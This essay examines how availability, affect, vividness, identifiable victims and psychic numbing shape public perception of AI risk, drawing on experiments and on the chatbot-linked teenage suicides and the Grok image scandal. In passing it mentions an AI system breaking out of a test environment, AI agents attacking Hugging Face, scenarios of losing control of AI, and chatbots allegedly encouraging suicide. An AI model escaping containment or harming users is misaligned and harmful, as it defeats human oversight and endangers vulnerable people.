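Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic examined newspaper coverage more fully in 1979. *Charting Death* quotes them as finding about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases together, with the homicide articles more than twice as long. The same passage states that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides. That figure is probably a mistake, since the mortality statistics used by Lichtenstein and colleagues give a ratio of about 92 to 1, but coverage was far out of proportion to deaths at either ratio.

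FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) summarizes a comparison by Our World in Data, which found that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News still overreport homicides and drug overdoses relative to cancer and heart disease. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania describes a study in which its member Calvin Isch searched 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020 and found one article about heart disease for every 323 deaths from it. FlowingData points out that readers come to the news for what is out of the ordinary, and heart disease kills about the same number of people each day. An AI system that breaks out of a test environment is news because it is out of the ordinary.

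Telling people that publicity and memorable details distort their estimates does not seem to make those estimates more accurate. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave some participants this explanation and asked them to correct for the distortion, but they did no better than participants who had heard no explanation. In a second attempt, the researchers showed people wrong answers from earlier groups and asked for better ones. The new answers were closer to the truth in 53.8 percent of cases with the explanation and 52.4 percent without it.

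### Remembering, imagining and being shown

Discussions of availability often mix up ease of recall, ease of imagining and vivid presentation. Ease of recall depends on past events, such as deaths a person has read about. Ease of imagining is how readily a person can make up an example. Vivid presentation is a feature of the message, such as a photograph beside a news story.

Tversky and Kahneman used a puzzle about committees to show that people's estimates of number can depend on how easily they imagine examples, even when they have none to remember. Ten people can form 45 committees of two and 45 committees of eight, because each choice of two members leaves eight others. Participants thought there were far more committees of two because small committees are easier to imagine.

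Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge unprecedented events in a similar way, by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely, but a single compelling story can make it seem probable. They also expected people to consider only the simplest stories, in which few things change and the changes don't affect one another. These were speculations that none of their ten experiments tested.

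If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, they should find some AI dangers much easier to believe in than others. No AI catastrophe has happened, so people have to imagine one to judge its likelihood. A criminal using AI to black out a city is a simple scenario with a familiar kind of villain. Losing control of AI involves a system that acquires goals nobody intended, developers who fail to notice, and some way for software to get power over the physical world, so it would seem less likely than the blackout even if it were not. The American poll in which more people worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents fits this prediction, though many people may have good reasons for that answer.

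Memory can also limit imagination. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in 1962 and called them "prisoners of their experience". They seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of those from floods they had recently lived through. This is a reason to doubt that a small AI disaster would alert people to the risk of a large one. It would make AI accidents easier to recall, but people might also conclude that this is about as bad as AI accidents get. Three Mile Island had the opposite effect, perhaps because people felt they understood reactors less well than floods.

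### Feeling and probability

Availability affects fear through belief, because a danger that comes easily to mind seems more likely. George Loewenstein and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that fear can also arise without a belief that the danger is likely. Someone on a glass floor high above a street may be sure it will hold and still be unable to step forward. This kind of fear depends on how clearly people can picture an outcome and how soon it might happen, and much less on whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

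Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a brief, painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median answers:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance of losing money rose 99-fold, the price people said they would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, but the same increase in the chance of the shock raised the price by less than half. The thought of a shock is unpleasant at any probability, so people were already willing to pay most of the price at 1 percent. Nobody received a shock or paid to avoid one, and people might have thought more carefully if the stakes had been real.

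The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that it leads the public to demand costly protection against unlikely dangers, especially after events like the attacks of 11 September. If AI catastrophe aroused similar fear, the public would react in much the same way whether experts put the chance at 1 percent or 10 percent.

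But people have to feel the fear first, and the German survey respondents who thought the end of humanity less bad than criminal misuse of AI apparently didn't. When an outcome stirs no feeling, people may treat a small chance of it as no chance at all. The theory therefore predicts strong alarm if people have an image that frightens them and indifference if they don't, but it does not predict which of the two will occur.

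#### The affect heuristic

People also judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much they like or dislike it in general. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. It would explain why the Germans who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea experimentally in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). People who read that a technology such as nuclear power had great benefits tended to judge its risks lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. The link between risk and benefit judgements was also stronger when people had to answer quickly, which suggests that they then relied on a general impression.

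A frightening AI accident could therefore make people think AI is less beneficial. Good feelings about AI also make warnings harder to believe, as they do for someone who enjoys using a chatbot every day. This second effect may be more important in ordinary times.

#### Flight insurance

In an often-cited study, *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people to imagine a flight to London and say what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance. People offered $14.12 on average for cover against death from terrorism, and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it can't be worth less than the first.

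No individual was inconsistent, because different people priced each policy. Those who read "any cause" presumably thought of death in general, or of nothing in particular, whereas the word "terrorism" brought a scene to mind.

The scene may have made death seem more likely, as the availability explanation predicts, or it may have frightened people into offering to pay more without changing their estimate of the odds. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the gap of about $2 between hypothetical prices is small. Still, the result suggests that people may value protection against one AI attack they can picture more than protection against AI risks of every kind. If so, politicians might win more support for a bill by naming a specific attack.

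### Whether vivid messages persuade

A vivid warning about AI may not persuade people better than a dry one. Psychologists in the 1970s inferred that vivid information would be more persuasive, but their experiments did not bear this out. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) uses the standard definition, by Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, under which information is vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete and rich in imagery, and close to the audience in time, space or sensory experience. Experimenters have made messages vivid by adding photographs, replacing abstract words with concrete ones, or telling one person's story instead of giving statistics.

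Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". Later researchers suggested that people believe in it anyway because vivid messages seem more persuasive. In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, participants thought a vivid message was more persuasive, but it changed their attitudes no more than a dull one did.

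Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vividness had a modest effect after all. They divided the difference between the vivid and dull groups by the spread of people's answers, which gave 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who received the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62 percent of those who received the dull one, compared with 50 percent if vividness had no effect.

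The true average is probably somewhat lower, because two of Blondé and Girandola's choices tend to enlarge the result. They left out studies that reported no significant effect without giving the underlying averages, and when an experiment had several degrees of vividness, they compared the most vivid version with the least. The effects also vary a great deal between studies. A test on 53 passers-by gave an effect on attitudes of 1.52, and one on 142 French students gave practically none.

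Blondé and Girandola found that the effect of vividness depended on how much of the message people recalled, how much they thought about it, and whether its topic was positive or negative. In one experiment they review, a vivid message had no advantage at first, and gained one only when people judged it later, from memory. In another, vividness helped only if the experimenters told people to think the message over. A vivid recorded editorial persuaded people less than an abstract one, apparently because the colourful details distracted them from the argument.

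Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argued that the effect of vividness depends on whether the information people have available is favourable to the message. A picture therefore helps if it brings supporting thoughts to mind and does harm if it brings up objections. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they used the same idea to explain why many experiments had found no effect. Presumably the favourable and unfavourable thoughts cancelled out. The theory is plausible, but a campaigner can't easily use it to predict a picture's effect without first finding out what the picture makes people think of.

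A vivid message can also influence judgement for reasons other than being easier to remember. In one experiment, photographs changed people's judgements and made the arguments more available to them, but a statistical analysis indicated that the greater availability did not cause the change in judgement.

Vividness may still matter outside the laboratory. Participants in an experiment read what they are given, but newspaper readers skip what bores them, so a photograph may have its greatest effect by getting someone to read the story at all. The experiments also mostly test material such as advertisements and health appeals, while a real disaster involves more than pictures, including deaths, repetition and official statements. Experiments that describe AI dangers to people directly are better evidence about AI, though they have their own difficulties.

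### *The Day After*

Tversky and Kahneman remarked that many people must have thought an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing one in a film. They gave no data, but something close to a test came ten years later, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Roughly 100 million people watched the drama, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of the survivors. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would turn the public against the Reagan administration's arms policy, and some conservatives feared it would.

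For *Before and After "The Day After": The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama* (1986), William Adams and colleagues surveyed people just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinions on nuclear policy. Other researchers found that the film affected how people thought and felt about nuclear war more than which policies they favoured.

One reason may be that the country had been arguing about nuclear weapons for years and most adults could already picture a mushroom cloud, so the film added little. The first convincing picture of a danger might affect people more than the hundredth. If so, nuclear war in 1983 would be a poor guide to AI, for which people have fewer settled images.

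Another reason is that the same fear can support opposing policies. Viewers who wanted disarmament could take the film as an argument for it, while Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC right after the broadcast and defended the administration's policy as the way to prevent such a war. President Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded there that the country needed both a deterrent and every effort to prevent such a war. If Reagan could be shaken by the film and still find in it support for what he already believed, it is less surprising that the public's views on policy hardly moved.

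### What people picture when they think of AI

Since images decide so much in these theories, it matters which ones people have of AI. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a sample of Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of them into 20 groups with the help of software. These are some of the groups:

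| AI is like … | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| a tool | 10% |
| a brain | 10% |
| a search engine | 9% |
| an assistant | 8% |
| a robot | 8% |
| a genie | 4% |
| a child | 4% |
| a friend | 2% |
| a god | 1% |
| a thief | 0.5% |

Few of these comparisons are frightening. The robot group includes references to the Terminator, the killer machine of the 1984 film, but also harmless robots that "try to think". Cheng and colleagues scored every answer for warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy it made AI seem, by comparing its wording with lists of warm and cold words. Nineteen of the 20 groups were warm on average, and only "thief" was cold. Over the period, the warmth of the answers rose by 41 percent and the share that made AI sound human rose by 34 percent. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer.

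These answers are limited evidence about fear. The question was about how AI works, and someone who compares it to a search engine may still worry about what criminals will do with it. The scoring software can also count a warm word as a warm feeling. One person compared AI to a tame wolf, for example, which suggests some danger too. The last answers date from August 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. Nearly two years later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and people may picture something different now.

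However, the metaphors are connected with attitudes. Demographics and use of AI alone accounted for 12 percent of the differences in trust. Adding the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human likeness raised this to 21 percent. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation more than those who read about it as a "beast". If metaphors for AI have a similar effect, a change in the common metaphor could change the policies people want, even without new facts about the danger.

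#### Films about hostile machines

Films such as *The Terminator* have given people a ready-made picture of AI out of control. This should make the danger seem more likely under the availability heuristic, because people do not have to invent the story themselves. But it could also make the danger easier to dismiss because, in Kisielius and Sternthal's terms, a warning illustrated with a metal skeleton brings to mind both a film and the fact that films are made up.

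Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closest to testing this in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on autonomous weapons. Americans who had seen a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. This is a correlation, and the films may attract people who already distrust machines. The experiment varied the order of the questions. When the questions about films came first, people who knew a lot of science fiction expressed stronger views on the weapons, in whichever direction they already leaned.

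Weapons that choose their own targets look much like the machines in films. Most other AI dangers do not, and the familiar image may make them harder to recognize. Tversky and Kahneman noted that once people have settled on one story about the future, they find it hard to think of others. Someone who expects dangerous AI to be a robot with a gun may not recognize it in a program that copies passwords from a company's server.

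## Named victims and large numbers

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to respond more to one named person than to a statistic. A name and a face give people something to picture, and charities have long built appeals around a single victim. The usual example of the effect is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 in donations from strangers. If the effect is large, one child harmed by a chatbot might move the public more than an estimate that AI could kill millions.

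### One girl or three million

The best-known experiment comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for filling in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Half the people first read a short lesson, which explained that specific people usually arouse stronger reactions than statistics do. These were the average gifts:

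| Letter | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson closed the gap by making people give less to Rokia, without noticeably increasing what they gave to the millions. In another of the experiments, with 159 people, a letter about Rokia alone raised an average of $2.38, and a letter with only the statistics raised $1.14. A letter with both raised $1.43, so adding the statistics seems to have weakened the story's effect.

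Small and colleagues attribute the gap to sympathy, but their data only partly support this. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, though their feelings predicted their donations better (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups).

Besides naming a victim, Rokia's letter promised that the money would go to her, and a donor may reasonably think that $3 can do more for one girl than for a famine. An earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein isolated the effect of identification better. People gave more towards a house for a needy family if the charity had already selected the family than if it had not yet done so, though nobody learned which family it was.

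### What the replications left

Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. According to a signed peer review by the psychologist Gilad Feldman, a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. With an effect that small, the average person who reads about an identified victim gives more than about 54 percent of the people who read about unidentified victims. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Relative to the spread of gifts, the gap between $2.83 and $1.17 was roughly eight times as large as this average effect. The largest study in the meta-analysis, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

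Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same results, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and their estimate fell to 0.002. The data were about 15 times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. The team also repeated the Rokia experiment with some changes and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an online atlas of replications, records this as a failure. Feldman co-authored that replication, so his summary is not neutral, but the low figure of 0.05 came from other researchers.

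*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) reports a replication of a different classic experiment, with 2,003 Americans. The original experiment had found that identifying victims increased giving only when there was a single victim. The replication did not support that finding.

A related finding has more support. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totaling 13,259 people, found that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows. But its data come from a similar literature, so publication bias may have inflated this result too.

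Putting a name and photograph on a harm therefore may not make people care more about it. Jessica McClure's case does not show that it will, since people remember her because donations came in and forget the many named children whose appeals raised little. The evidence still supports the weaker but useful conclusion that some individual cases attract enormous sympathy, and that sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

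### How feeling changes with the number of victims

Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, took a formula for it from research on the senses. A light with four times the intensity of another may look only twice as bright. If *N* is the number of lives and *V* their felt value, the same kind of curve is

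*V* = *k* × *N*^β

where *k* sets the units and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. If β is 1, a thousand deaths feel a thousand times as bad as one. With β = 0.5 and *k* = 1, *V* is the square root of *N*:

| Deaths | Total felt value | Felt value per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The curve also affects how valuable a rescue seems. Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 reduces the felt loss by 13.1, from 44.7 to 31.6. Cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000 saves just as many people but reduces the felt loss by only 1.6.

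The value of β is uncertain. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study of how people perceive war death tolls that estimated β at 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times the deaths would seem about twice as great. (They say three times as great, which would require a β of 0.5.) When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared.

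Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students to imagine sending a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive in a camp of any size. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated its benefit at 6.46 in camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 in camps of 250,000. They chose to send it 93 percent of the time when the camp was small and 59 percent of the time when it was large.

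Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of these experiments in five rounds with 4,799 people. The plane experiment replicated both times. The other experiment, in which participants compare a refugee programme with an unrelated one such as road repairs, gave the opposite result all three times: people preferred to save lives in the larger camp. Numbing therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the choice. It is also unclear whether the plane experiment measured feeling, since students may have thought that solving a small part of a huge problem was a poor use of a plane.

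*Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006) makes the stronger claim that people who would exert themselves to rescue one person often become indifferent to the same person as "one of many". On the square-root curve, each extra death still adds some feeling, whereas indifference would require total feeling to fall as deaths rise. The experiments support flattening better than a fall. Most of them measured help for victims, so they provide little evidence about whether larger death tolls would make people less afraid of a danger that could kill them too.

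### Extinction and near-extinction

Human extinction would involve the largest possible number of deaths, but many philosophers think it would also be bad because nobody would live afterwards. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether the public agrees. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

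Someone who only counts deaths should judge the step to 80 percent dead as worse than the step from there to extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion, a ratio of four to one without any numbing. On the square-root curve, the ratio is about eight and a half to one. Someone who cares mainly about the long future should judge the step to extinction as worse, because humanity can recover from the smaller catastrophe.

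Most people answered as if they were counting deaths. Schubert and colleagues then varied the question, and these are the shares who thought the step to extinction was the greater one:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
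| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to draw attention away from immediate suffering, and they raised the share who chose the step to extinction in three of four comparisons. The rise for sterility in the American sample could be due to chance. The reminder raised the share more, which suggests that many people had not thought about the distant future until someone mentioned it. The happy future version had the largest effect, but it also told people something nobody could know. Of 28 people devoted to preventing extinction, 24 chose the step to extinction without any prompting.

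Most people may see a warning that AI could kill everyone as only somewhat worse than a warning that it could kill most people. The advocate giving the first warning may be thinking of trillions of future lives, while the listener may be thinking of his or her children.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys in which the median American participant put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5 percent. In one of them, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Polls about AI show a similar gap between how concerned people say they are and how prominent the issue is for them.

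Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it should be the top priority. The median American answer was 30 percent. Among people first asked about a risk to a single city of a million, the median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among people not asked that question. The city question hardly changed the priority people gave to extinction over issues such as health care, and a short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change it either. These priorities do not seem to come from a calculation, so a campaigner who persuades people that the risk is higher may not persuade them to put it first.

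### The deaths of two teenagers

Cases in which AI harmed named people have had more political effect than the laboratory results would suggest. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Few people outside his family knew of a connection with AI until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The *New York Times* published a long article on the case the same week. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and the *Times* also covered the case. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families,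 so her case produced no verdict on what caused her son's death.

In both cases, the parents made the story public, with help from lawyers and advocacy groups that had spent years suing social media companies. Garcia also campaigned for a bill on companion chatbots, which Steve Padilla introduced in the California senate in January 2025. She and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee that September.

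Governor Gavin Newsom signed Padilla's bill, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

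The companies moved faster. Character.AI announced new protections for minors when Garcia sued, and a year later it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. OpenAI promised changes on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls about five weeks later.

There were other pressures to act. Parents and legislators had worried about social media for years, and many regretted acting too late. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and the report led to a Senate investigation before the Raines sued. The Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September, after both the report and the lawsuit. Padilla's bill was already far along when Adam Raine's case became public, so his death can at most have helped it through the last stages.

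A sad story about a named victim does not always lead to legislation. In 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man in his thirties after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. His widow spoke about it under a pseudonym, and the case drew international coverage, but no comparable law followed. This may be because he was an adult, because chatbots were newer, or because his family did not bring a prominent lawsuit, but one case can't show which difference mattered. It is still a reason not to judge the power of named victims only from cases that ended in legislation.

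Identifying victims may also matter for reasons that have little to do with sympathy. A court needs a plaintiff who suffered a particular injury, a legislative committee needs witnesses, and a newspaper needs someone to interview. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate made headlines too, but only identifiable people could sue the company or return to the state capitol for each vote. Donation experiments leave out these legal, political and media roles, so the effect of identification could be near zero in them and still be strong in politics.

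### The images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Individual women described in interviews what had happened to them. The best known, Ashley St. Clair, has a child with Elon Musk and sued his company xAI, which makes Grok.

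This harm had named victims and a very large number of others, and the reaction was quick. In the second week of January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later.

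Much of the law had been prepared before the scandal. Britain had passed a law against creating such images but had not brought it into force, and the scandal led ministers to do so within weeks. They had also announced a ban on "nudification" tools in December 2025. The United States had enacted the Take It Down Act in May 2025, after teenage victims of fake images campaigned for it with Melania Trump's support. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

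The European Union's ban was a more direct response. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify and postpone parts of the EU's AI Act. After the scandal, legislators added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

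The table compares the speed of the responses, counting from each lawsuit or, for Grok, from the last days of December 2025.

| Case | First company response | First official step | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III | At once | California bill, 3 months | SB 243 signed, 12 months |
| Adam Raine | At once | Federal inquiry, 16 days | SB 243 signed, 7 weeks |
| Grok images | About 2 weeks | Regulators' demands, within days | EU ban in force, 7 months; applies, 11 months |

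Seven weeks is misleadingly short, because the bill predated the Raines' lawsuit. Twelve months is a better guide to how long a state may take to write a law in response to a case.

### Fear of AI or anger at companies

These reactions were arguably closer to anger than to fear of AI. The parents accused particular companies of selling a defective product to children, and Grok's critics blamed Musk for failing to stop an obvious abuse. Small and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one and punished him more. The lawsuits over the teenagers' deaths had identified defendants as well as identified victims, and it is hard to know which mattered more. Concern for children also played a part, and experiments on messages about harm to children can test that more directly.

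The laws fit this objection. SB 243 requires warnings, reminders and crisis procedures, much as a consumer law might for a dangerous toy. It does not limit how capable a model may be or require anyone to test whether people can keep control of it. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter child-protection bill that would have let minors use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared the bill would amount to a ban.

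The EU case is more telling, because the act that bans the images also postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. If alarm about a particular harm spread easily to AI in general, it would have been harder to pass the ban and the delay together.

The cases still matter despite this objection, because they gave legislators practice in regulating AI companies, and groups that formed to protect children may later support broader rules. But California has also legislated on catastrophic risk without a named victim. Two weeks before he signed SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its supporters relied on expert warnings, a year of negotiation after the veto of an earlier bill, and the backing of at least one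 large developer, Anthropic.

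## Experiments that describe AI risk as extinction, job loss or harm to children

Experiments that vary the message can compare harm to children with other AI dangers more directly than the teenagers' cases. When people have to choose between short messages, they prefer ones about jobs and children to ones about extinction. But people who read or hear warnings of extinction tend to become somewhat more concerned about it and don't seem to become less concerned about present harms.

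### Headlines about extinction and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test the common criticism that extinction warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

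In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read nothing. The first group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, the second's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and its impact if it occurred.

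The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
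| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is small, and Hoes and Gilardi suspected that the question used to measure it conflated likelihood with impact.

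The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger June experiment. Judging by the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect in June was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but a fall as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans.

Participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Psychic numbing might contribute to this odd result, and so might the scale, because someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. The ratings don't fully support the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, because a person can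 think biased software is much more likely than extinction and still find extinction more alarming.

The experiments also tested distraction only in individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that they leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. That could happen even if individuals can worry about two dangers at once, because a legislative committee, for example, may have time for only one bill.

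### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." They had 1,063 Americans judge the messages on 20 and 21 October 2025.

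Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(*B* − *W*) / *S*

where *B* is the number of times people picked it as best, *W* the number of times they picked it as worst, and *S* the number of times they saw it. With these numbers of people and questions, each message would appear about 3,500 times. One that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score 500 / 3,500, or 0.14. A score of zero means that a message won and lost equally often.

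Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. The message about the therapist scored so badly that mental health would have averaged zero without it.

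MaxDiff scores only compare the messages with one another. Every respondent saw messages and there was no control group, so the scores are not effect sizes like those from the headline experiments. The jobs messages would rank first whether they led one reader in five or one in five thousand to sign a petition, and the extinction messages could rank last even if each worked fairly well alone. Each theme's average also depends on only three sentences, so one weak sentence, such as the therapist message, can matter a lot.

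Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give another reason to doubt job loss as a campaign theme. Participants cared about employment but rarely connected their own risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Harm to children may be a better theme. The three messages about it had the most consistent scores, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

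Internet searches also rose more in response to those deaths than to warnings of extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk, and barely changed during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the Raines sued, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Curiosity about the news can cause such increases, so they don't show that people wanted new laws.

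Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and want regulation to reduce it, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak.

### Three proposed barriers to extinction messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also offers three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. Trippenbach and colleagues took these reasons from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

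#### Avoiding thoughts of death

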